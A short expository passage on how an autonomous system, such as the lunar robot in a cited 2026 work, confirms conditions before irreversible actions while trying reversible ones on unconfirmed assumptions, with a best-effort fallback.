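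A system can also prepare for wrong assumptions by treating reversible and irreversible actions differently. The robot in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) takes an irreversible action only after confirming that the necessary conditions hold. It may try reversible actions on unconfirmed assumptions, since a mistake wastes only a limited amount of time. The proof that this works assumes that the robot's sensors report the true state. If the robot reaches a state where no guarantee is possible, it can still follow a best-effort policy.
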